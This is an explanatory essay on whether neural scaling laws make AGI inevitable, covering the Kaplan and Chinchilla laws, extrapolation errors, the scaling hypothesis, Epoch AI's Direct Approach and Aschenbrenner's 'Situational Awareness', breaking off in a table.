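# Do scaling laws make AGI inevitable?

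## What scaling laws say, and what the inference to AGI adds

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere have found that the error of language models falls along a smooth curve as these quantities grow. Some people take such curves as evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people, is coming. The best-known statement of that case is Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", and some who share the view call AGI inevitable. Critics reply that one can infer little from a curve of prediction error about which abilities a larger model will have, or about whether model size, data and computing power will keep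 growing.

### Loss, compute and the stages of training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a huge body of text through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next.

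Loss is the model's average error at this task, so lower is better. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. A probability of 1 gives an error of zero, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so "log-perplexity" and "loss" are the same number. A model with a perplexity of 7 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. A model that had learned nothing and gave the same probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8.

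Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model. Training compute is commonly approximated as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the corrections. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations.

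After pretraining, developers train models further, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review to which over 100 experts contributed, that recent improvements have come increasingly from this later training and from using more compute when the model is run. The two classic scaling laws cover neither, because they describe only pretraining loss.

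### Kaplan's law: loss as a power of compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When developers divide compute well between model size and data, the result is

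L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and the way the text is cut into tokens. This is a power law. Plotted with both axes in powers of ten, it is a straight line. There are sister laws for the number of parameters (exponent 0.076) and for the amount of data (0.095), each valid when nothing else is the bottleneck. The shape of the network mattered little by comparison: the ratio of its width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. The relation with compute held over eight orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten.

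Because the exponent is small, large increases in compute reduce the loss only modestly. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 percent. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21 percent, and a thousand times by 29 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, a little over a million. The law therefore describes steady improvement, but each further 11 percent cut takes ten times as much compute as the last.

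Better algorithms soften this, though how much is disputed. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* argues that algorithmic progress lowers only the constant factor. If improving quality took exponentially more compute last year, it still does this year, though about a third as much in total. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, treats the C in the formula as an abstract amount of work, so the practical burden depends on how efficiently hardware and software deliver that work as well as on the exponent. The two positions are compatible, because a single threefold saving leaves the curve as steep as before, but a threefold saving every year for thirteen years would supply the factor of a million. Forecasters therefore often count in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

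### The Chinchilla law and its floor

Kaplan's formula cannot hold for ever, since it sends the loss towards zero as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation at the upper end of their data but wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually". The second classic law builds the flattening in. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted

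L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a cup of", for example, both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable, and no knowledge of language is enough to determine the next word. The term A / N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and B / D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of data. A and B set how large these terms are, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

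DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the exponents taken to four decimal places, the formula gives it a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.22, for a total loss of 1.97. Most of the avoidable error came from too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty rises to 0.09 and its data penalty falls to 0.14, for a total of 1.92. This lowers perplexity only slightly, from about 7.1 to 6.8, but Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of downstream tasks, the tasks people care about as opposed to predicting text. It gained more than seven points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in usefulness, and neither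 formula converts one into the other.

The floor also means that, under this law, no amount of compute can halve Chinchilla's loss, because half would be 0.96, well below E. More compute shrinks only the excess above the floor. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) puts the exponent for that excess at 0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it and fifty times removes half. Fifty is far less than the millionfold increase needed to halve the loss under Kaplan's law, but it halves only the excess, which is a small part of the total. For a model like Chinchilla, ten times the compute would reduce the total loss by only about 4 percent.

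### Why the two laws disagreed

The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws differ on how to divide scarce compute between model size and data. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026), an overview with a section on reconciling them, describes this division as the core of the subject. In Kaplan's fit, the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. In the Chinchilla fit, model size and data both grow roughly as C^0.5, so each should increase a little over threefold. For two years before the Chinchilla fit, most developers followed Kaplan's and trained models of very different sizes on about 300 billion tokens each.

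Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token of the vocabulary into a list of numbers. This table is a negligible share of a large model, but it makes up half of a model with around ten million other parameters. Leaving it out curves the relation at small sizes, so a straight line fitted there has the wrong slope. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, simulated twenty models across Kaplan's range of sizes and counted parameters Kaplan's way. The exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five very small models. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74.

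That explanation is probably incomplete. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets and found three causes for its difference from the Chinchilla result: the uncounted computation in the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up phase at the start of training, and training algorithm settings that should vary with model size. Correcting these gave the Chinchilla result. Hoffmann's team had attributed the difference to the schedule by which Kaplan's runs reduced the size of each adjustment, but neither later study supports that explanation. The evidence for the Chinchilla allocation is therefore good, though the reasons for Kaplan's error took two more years to find. Kaplan's lines were straight over six orders of magnitude in model size, yet the advice drawn from them failed for larger models.

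### What fitting errors do to extrapolation

A formula can match its data almost perfectly and go wrong beyond them. The Chinchilla law itself is an example. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt from the research institute Epoch AI, partly reconstructed the original data and challenged the published confidence intervals. The refit has a higher floor (E = 1.82) and a data penalty that shrinks faster (β = 0.37 in place of 0.28). Putting the same models into both versions gives these losses:

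| Model | Original constants | Epoch AI's constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion, 1.4 trillion) | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Unlimited size and data | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two fits are indistinguishable in the middle of the measured range but diverge as models grow. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the refit leaves about a third less room for improvement. The bottom rows are the relevant ones for estimating how much further pretraining can go, and the fit is least certain there.

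Newer work finds the same weakness in other data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that combines the Kaplan and Chinchilla forms. In one large set of training runs, the Chinchilla form accounts for 99.5 percent of the variation, yet its error far outside the fitted range is about three times its error inside it. The new law is more accurate than the Chinchilla form inside the range but hardly better far outside it. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) finds that laws fitted to runs with the same ratio of tokens to parameters predict poorly at other ratios. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) adds that the equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change a study's conclusions.

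The curve may also bend for a deeper reason. In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) split the loss into three components and found that only one follows a robust power law. That component dominates in small models, but its share shrinks as models grow, which they think explains why the familiar law breaks down at large scale. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed a slight curvature, with forecasts based on small models differing from those based on larger ones, but left it out of their analysis. Their results also assume that the model sees each piece of text about once, which becomes harder to ensure as the amount of text used in training approaches the amount available.

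Scaling laws are still useful for forecasting. The Chinchilla model confirmed a prediction about how to allocate a fixed compute budget. More recently, Liang's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) reports that Marin, a model-building project, published a forecast loss of 2.252 for a run of 10^23 operations before starting it, and that the finished model did slightly better. Developers use scaling laws for forecasts of this kind, one run ahead and with a known recipe. Forecasting many orders of magnitude ahead is riskier. Bengio and colleagues call scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and warn that they may break down at amounts of compute or data beyond current experience. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different experimental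 settings can have different slopes.

### Four claims that people run together

Even if the scaling curves continue, the implications for AGI depend on which of several claims someone is making, and people who argue about scaling often switch between them.

The weakest claim is that AGI is possible, meaning that some machine could do nearly all the cognitive work of skilled people. Scaling laws have little bearing on this claim. Anyone who thinks the human brain is a physical system has a reason to believe it that long predates language models.

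The scaling hypothesis is the much stronger claim that enlarging known kinds of models will produce AGI without a fundamentally new idea. If AGI arrives only after somebody finds a new way for machines to learn, the hypothesis will have been false even though AGI was possible. People can disagree about what counts as fundamentally new. Some may regard reinforcement learning on top of pretraining as a departure from scaling, while others may see it as one more thing to scale.

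Even someone who accepts the scaling hypothesis needs further premises to predict when AGI will arrive, because neither formula contains time. They relate loss only to parameters, data and compute. Predicting a date also requires a forecast of how fast compute and data will grow, and the level of loss or effective compute at which AGI appears, which nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030, all of which they consider plausible, ranging from stalled progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks.

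The last claim, that AGI cannot be avoided, is about people and institutions. A scaling law predicts roughly what loss a model will reach if someone trains it at a given size on a given amount of data, but it gives no reason to think that someone will. "Inevitable" can mean that AGI is very likely given how companies and governments now behave, or, more strictly, that no decision open to them would prevent it. Evidence about present incentives can support the first claim without supporting the second.

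### The four steps of the inference

To get from the measured curves to inevitable AGI, an argument has to establish four things in turn.

1. The inputs keep growing, and loss keeps falling. The scaling laws support the second half of this, within the limits of extrapolation. The first half is a matter of chips, electricity, text and money, on which the laws are silent.

2. Lower loss brings new abilities. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with proving a theorem or running a business. Researchers measure abilities separately, on individual benchmarks or with a capability index, a single score for each model computed from its results on many benchmarks. Some abilities appear to be emergent, which means that they are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and that the smaller models' scores did not foretell them. If so, a smooth curve of loss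 may be a poor guide to what a model will be able to do and when.

3. The abilities add up to general intelligence. A model could improve on every benchmark that researchers have written and still lack something that skilled people use every day, such as learning a new job over several months. Whether gains carry over to work unlike anything in the training data is the heart of this step.

4. Nobody stops the process. Even if larger models would become AGI, somebody has to build them. Governments could forbid it, companies could agree on limits, or investors could decide that the return is too small and withdraw.

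Someone can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth, in which case AGI is within reach but people can still decline to build it. Rejecting the second or third step leaves AGI possible by some other route, but the scaling laws are then no longer a reason to expect it. AGI is inevitable by this argument only if all four steps hold, so doubts about each step add up. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, is left with about a 66% chance that all four do.

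## The case that scaling leads to general intelligence

### From "The Bitter Lesson" to the scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis builds on a pattern that AI researchers noticed before large language models existed. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He gave four examples. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Twenty years later, the same happened in Go, where programs combined search with learning by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed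 methods such as searching for edges.

Sutton wrote that in each case, building in human knowledge helped at first but later held back progress, until a rival approach won by using more computation. He attributed this to the exponentially falling cost of computation, which lets methods that can use more of it eventually overtake those that cannot.

Sutton's essay compares two ways of attacking a problem. He did not mention language models or argue that either way leads to general intelligence. The economist Brad DeLong, reposting the essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), asked on how wide a range of problems search and learning keep winning.

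In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in May 2020 just after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that intelligence comes from applying simple neural units and learning algorithms to varied experience at an enormous scale. In the strong form of the hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that they can enlarge uniformly, they need only train bigger networks and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". Gwern compared this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain. He attributed a weaker hypothesis to DeepMind, under which researchers must still invent the components of intelligence one by one but can then enlarge each of them.

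Gwern's main evidence was GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. He had expected the scaling curve to start bending before 100 billion parameters, but it had not done so at 175 billion. Many readers were less impressed. Two years later, Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the consensus at the time was "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper".

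### What leaders of the laboratories hold

Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and now runs Anthropic, has held a version of the scaling hypothesis since 2017. His version, which he calls the "big blob of compute", holds that progress depends on a few inputs, chiefly compute, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training and an objective that developers can keep scaling, and that clever techniques matter little. In a February 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that "a country of geniuses in a data center" was probably a few years away and gave it a 90 percent chance of arriving within ten years. By the "end" of the exponential, he meant that AI was approaching human level, not that progress was about to slow.

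Amodei also said that reinforcement learning now scales as pretraining does, with performance rising steadily each time developers multiply the compute. This extends the scaling hypothesis, which in Gwern's 2020 version rested mainly on predicting text, to a second kind of training with a different objective.

Amodei is more confident about where scaling leads than about when it will pay off. He told the same interviewer that Anthropic spends more cautiously than its rivals because even a slight miscalculation could sink the company (Fortune, 2026). He also doesn't treat the pace of progress as fixed. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that developers must slow down (Amodei, 2026).

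Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, bases his argument on text prediction. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes the many methods of modern AI as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he expects further transformative abilities as the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own test data falls to about 0.7.

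These people see unpublished results, which is a reason to take their views seriously. They also lead companies whose value depends on the hypothesis, so the argument can't rest on their authority.

### Prediction, compression and understanding

Pachocki equates predicting with compressing, and the equivalence is exact. If a model gives a token probability p, an ideal code can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and a token with probability one eighth takes three. A better predictor gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually occur, so it needs fewer bits. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that arithmetic coding, a standard technique, comes within a couple of bits of the ideal total for a long text. A model's loss is therefore the average length per token of text compressed using the model, apart from a change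 of units (researchers usually state loss in natural-logarithm units, or nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats).

Greene tested this on a megabyte of news articles from 2026, published after the release of the Qwen3 models he used. The uncompressed text took 8 bits per byte. The common compression program gzip reduced it to 3.03, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.80, and one with 14 billion to 0.60.

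The recipient also needs the model to decompress the file. Even the smallest model takes up 600 megabytes, and counting it raises the compressed size to about 4,800 bits per byte. The model would beat zstd, a stronger conventional program, only on files larger than about 2.9 gigabytes. Prequential coding removes the need to send the model. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and train them in the same way on each batch of text after it is sent. The length of the whole message is then the sum of the losses over the training run, plus the length of a short program. In this sense, pretraining compresses the training data.

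Mathematically, a model's loss equals the unpredictability of the text itself plus a penalty that is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Any regularity the model misses therefore raises its loss, including regularities that exist because of logic, physics or what a character in a story wants.

Gwern described what a language model would have to learn as its loss fell. A model that guesses characters at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning letter frequencies lowers this to about 5, learning spelling to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words to just under 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that, even large gains in understanding barely lower the loss. Always choosing the right pronoun for "Janelle", rather than guessing between "he" and "she", would lower it by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track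 of the fact that someone in a story died ten sentences ago would lower it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Gwern concluded that "the last bits are deepest", because once a model has learned the easy patterns, only reasoning can reduce its error further.

The conjecture begins with the claim that real models will reduce their loss in this way. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, call this the compression hypothesis, which holds that a model can predict text it has never seen only by learning something like a simulation of the process that produced it. The mathematics constrains only a network's output probabilities, not what happens inside it or which regularities it will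 learn first.

Gwern argued that shortcuts take up too much room as the data grow. A small network can memorise some sums, and a table of a few thousand answers may take less room than a procedure for addition. Web-scale data contain far too many sums for a table, so at some point the procedure becomes the more compact way to predict them. There is some direct evidence for this. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic, cites a network that researchers trained only on written move lists from the board game Othello. They could reconstruct the position on the board from the network's internals, though nobody had given it the rules. This shows that a network can build a model of a simple world from text, but a board game is far simpler than everything people write about.

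Patel's Skeptic also replies that the training algorithm did the compressing and the model is merely the result. Einstein was intelligent because he could discover relativity, and knowing it afterwards did not make him more intelligent. On this view, a model can contain the regularities of human writing without being able to find new ones. The best answer available in 2020 was that GPT-3 could learn tasks from its prompt, which meant the finished model was doing some learning itself.

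Gwern himself called the argument "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him. He thought training might need more text than exists or vastly larger networks, or that the networks might learn only surface facts. The measured curve changed his mind, so the case for the hypothesis rests on experiments at least as much as on information theory.

Later evidence undercuts one part of Gwern's argument. He took human prediction, at about 0.7 bits per character, as the level at which a model would have to understand everything a person does. A summary in the newsletter essay *Scaling Hypothesis* gives his estimate that reaching this level would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. But *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) found that people were consistently worse at the task than GPT-2-large, a small model that nobody considers generally intelligent.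 A model can therefore match people's average loss without being generally intelligent. Gwern also stated a stricter condition, that the model should predict every string as well as a person could, including strings that call for careful reasoning. The finding doesn't refute that condition, but no scaling law measures whether a model meets it.

### Intelligence as the logarithm of resources

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stated the hypothesis as a rule in *Three Observations* (2025), writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Those resources are chiefly training compute, data, and compute for running the model. By this rule, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so going from 10 units of compute to 100 helps as much as going from a million to ten million.

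How much this claims depends on how one measures intelligence. Taking logarithms of Kaplan's law gives

−log L = 0.050 × (log C − log C₀)

Altman's rule for training compute restates Kaplan's law if intelligence is defined as −log L, where L is the loss. If intelligence instead means the ability to do a job, the rule is a further claim that needs its own evidence. The Chinchilla law complicates even the first definition because it includes a floor, E, below which the loss cannot fall. Under that law, −log L levels off as compute grows, and only −log (L − E) keeps rising steadily.

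With a logarithmic relationship, each equal step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before, which seems to count against further scaling. Altman's other two observations are meant to address this problem. He says the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and cites a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He also says the economic value of equal steps in intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning that each step multiplies value by more than the previous step did. If each step multiplied value by exactly ten, the return on investment would stay constant. If the multiplier grew from there, each step would bring a higher return than the last, and Altman sees no reason for investment to stop soon.

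The economic argument depends mostly on the last observation, and Altman offers no measurement of it. He also defines AGI loosely as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. A system could meet that definition and still be unable to do much of the cognitive work that skilled people do.

### The Direct Approach: from loss to human-level work

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to calculate how low the loss must go, which neither the compression argument nor Altman's rule specifies. Epoch AI calls it the Direct Approach. The method rests on the same assumption as the Turing test: if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a skilled person's, the model is at least as competent as that person. Barnett and Besiroglu then use the loss to calculate how much text the expert would need to tell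 the two apart.

Imagine an ideal judge who knows the exact probabilities that both the human writer and the model assign to every token. The judge starts with even odds and updates them after each token. When the text is human, the logarithm of the odds in favour of "human" grows on average by the model's excess loss, which is its loss minus the irreducible loss. The text needed for a confident verdict is therefore

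tokens needed ≈ ln(required odds) / excess loss per token

Suppose the excess is 0.01 nats per token and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the judge needs about 4.6 / 0.01 = 460 tokens, or roughly a page of text. Liu notes in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that halving the excess doubles the amount of text needed. Under the Chinchilla law, halving the excess takes between 50 and 90 times the compute, depending on the fit.

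Real judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the judge's updates by a "slowdown" factor. With a slowdown of 53, the judge in the example needs about 24,000 tokens instead of 460. A model's "k-performance" is their term for the amount of text a given judge needs. A chess program with a k-performance of 250 moves would finish almost any game before a grandmaster could reliably identify it, so it should play about as well as a grandmaster.

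To get a forecast, one has to choose a task and a judge. Epoch AI took writing a scientific paper as the task, because AI that could do research might change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. A typical paper has about 5,600 tokens. For the slowdown, an internal poll gave a median of 53 and a range, from the 15th to the 85th percentile, of about 10 to 290. Chinchilla's excess loss is 0.23 nats under the original fit. Putting these numbers into the method, with odds of 100 to 1, gives:

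| Slowdown | Text needed to identify Chinchilla | Compute to go undetected for a whole paper |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 tokens | about 10^33 operations |
| 53 | 1,060 tokens | about 3 × 10^28 |
| 290 | 5,800 tokens | no more than Chinchilla used (6 × 10^23) |

The slowdown is a guess, and varying it changes the compute estimate by more than nine orders of magnitude. A slowdown at the high end implies that a model from 2022 could already write passable research papers, which is plainly false. Barnett and Besiroglu adjusted their distribution because it gave some weight to amounts of compute that developers had already used. They also designed an experiment to measure the slowdown, in which volunteers would reveal a text word by word and earn rewards for identifying its source quickly and with well-calibrated confidence. The scaling law adds further uncertainty, since Epoch AI's later refit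 of the Chinchilla constants lowers the middle estimate more than thirtyfold.

Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound because imitation is sufficient for competence but not necessary. A Go program can play superbly in a style no human would use, and a model might similarly do good research long before its papers could pass as human. Some other kind of training might also produce that competence with less compute. The bound holds only if the scaling law continues and the chosen values are right. To turn it into a central estimate, Epoch AI moved the required compute two sevenths of the way toward 10^25 operations, measured in orders of magnitude, so 10^32 became 10^30. Combined with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, this gave a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029.

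Epoch AI said these figures were not its authors' considered views. Besiroglu, one of the method's inventors, came to expect a much later date, which as of April 2025 was 2045 or later, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025).

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant but described it as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. He doubted that people update as an ideal judge would, only more slowly. A judge who knew about the slowdown could correct for it, and people also make mistakes in the wrong direction. He also wondered whether language behaves as a stable statistical process, as the approach assumes, in texts that contain new discoveries.

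Sempere's point about rare giveaways is more damaging than he suggested. Developers measure loss on human text, so the loss barely reflects blunders that only the model makes. Suppose a model is perfect except that at every step it puts a thousandth of its probability on continuations that no human would write. Its excess loss is only 0.001 nats, so the formula predicts that an ideal judge needs 4,600 tokens to catch it and a judge with a slowdown of 53 needs 244,000. But anyone who recognises such a blunder will catch the model after 1,000 tokens on average.

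The slowdown also weakens the assumption the method rests on. Fooling a judge who overlooks 98 percent of the evidence would be much weaker evidence of competence than fooling one who checks every calculation and repeats every experiment. A larger slowdown makes the target easier to reach, but reaching it then tells us less about competence. The Direct Approach is valuable because it makes explicit what someone must assume to infer human-level work from loss, but its dates depend too heavily on guesses to count as independent evidence that AGI is near.

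### Sceptics' failed predictions

Many people who accept the scaling hypothesis were persuaded more by the track record of language models than by theory. Sceptics have repeatedly named things that language models could not do, and later models have done them.

After GPT-3, the essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would sound better at abstract reasoning, but "little will come of it". In 2026 an OpenAI model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Patel notes that the psychologist Steven Pinker pointed to failures of common sense in ChatGPT that were gone in GPT-4 a month later.

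Patel's debate from December 2023 records what sceptics then thought was missing. His Skeptic argued that models could not handle long tasks, citing scores of 1.7 percent for GPT-4 and 4.8 percent for Claude 2 on SWE-bench, a test of resolving real problems in software projects. By late 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Skeptic also said nobody had shown that reinforcement learning increases a model's underlying abilities. By February 2026, Amodei was describing steady gains from it across many kinds of task.

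When new models solve tasks that sceptics said they would fail, this is evidence for scaling because the two sides expected different results. Suppose each of five named tasks had a 20 percent chance of being solved by the next models under a sceptical theory, and an 80 percent chance under the scaling hypothesis. Five successes would then favour scaling by 4^5, or about 1,000 to 1. That calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and fairly chosen, and neither is true. One new model often solves several at once. Sceptics also tend to pick tasks that current models only just fail and that are easy to test in writing, which are the tasks most likely to be solved next. They rarely pick work that takes months or that nobody knows how to grade.

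It is also unclear what caused the improvement. The models that overturned the predictions of 2023 were larger, but developers had also added reinforcement learning, step-by-step reasoning and tools. Their success is evidence against the claim that language models had reached a dead end, but weaker evidence that enlarging them is enough. Benchmark scores can also mislead. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a vetted version of the SWE-bench test, had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026).

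The believers' record is hard to score because they seldom said in advance which abilities would appear at which size. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that this makes the strong hypothesis unfalsifiable as it stands, because any new ability counts in its favour and believers can always say that a missing one needs a larger model. Gwern conceded in 2020 that he knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's abilities would appear, or who could say what the next models would learn. People inside the laboratories have also misjudged the pace. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, its chief scientist, Pachocki, called recent progress "surprisingly slow" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*).

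Models have passed specific limits that people had named, which refutes those limits but does not rule out others further on. Patel thought that believers had understood recent progress better than sceptics, and in 2023 he gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040. He gave the other 30 percent to the possibility that the Skeptic was right about language models and anything like them.

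## Aschenbrenner's argument in "Situational Awareness"

The scaling hypothesis does not include a date for AGI, but Aschenbrenner (2024) proposed one in *Situational Awareness*. He estimated how fast the inputs to AI had grown in the four years before GPT-4, projected similar growth to the end of 2027, and asked what kind of model would result.

### The author and the claim

Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University at nineteen and worked for the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until FTX collapsed. In 2023 he joined the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. He said he had only asked three outside researchers to comment on a safety document, and that the real reason was a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that the memo was the reason. Two months later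 he published the 165-page essay and announced a hedge fund that bets on companies likely to gain from AI. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, according to Goldman's 2025 profile of him in Fortune.

The fund gives Aschenbrenner a financial interest in the forecast. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, reports that the fund lost about $35 billion in July 2026 and was still up 88.5 percent for the year. These results are a poor test of the forecast, because an investor who correctly predicts demand for chips can make money whether or not AGI follows.

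Aschenbrenner makes his argument about scaling in the essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. His central claim is that models could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, which he calls "strikingly plausible". This is far weaker than calling AGI inevitable, because a plausible outcome may still be unlikely. He is bolder later in the chapter, where he writes that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", and in the introduction, where he predicts superintelligence by the end of the decade without qualification. In an addendum, he says only that the single most likely year for AGI falls later this decade, and that people can reasonably disagree about the median.

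His definition of AGI also shifts. In one passage, AGI is a system that could fully do his own job or that of an AI researcher. In another, it is one that could automate nearly every job that people can do remotely. He connects the two by arguing that automated researchers would quickly solve whatever problems remained. That is a separate argument, about AI speeding up its own development, and it does not follow from the scaling curves.

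### Adding up the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner attributes the progress between GPT-2 and GPT-4 to more physical compute, greater algorithmic efficiency and "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so gains in each can be added when measured in orders of magnitude (his "OOMs").

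He used Epoch AI's estimates of the compute OpenAI used for training: about 4 × 10^21 operations for GPT-2 in 2019, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4. He counted the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. The longer trend for leading models was about half an order of magnitude a year. He thought two more orders of magnitude were very likely by the end of 2027, which would take a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, and three were plausible, at a cost of $100 billion or more.

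Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute is needed to reach the same performance. In image recognition, where researchers had published most of their methods, it improved by about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with more uncertainty. Four years at that rate would add up to two orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner counted only one to two between GPT-2 and GPT-4, because GPT-3 was mostly an enlarged GPT-2 and OpenAI reportedly finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022. He expected a further one to three by 2027, with a best guess of two.

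The table shows the sum in orders of magnitude. The middle column multiplies his yearly rates by four, and the compute figure under "best guess" follows from his total of five.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | To 2027, low end | To 2027, yearly rates × 4 | To 2027, best guess | To 2027, high end |
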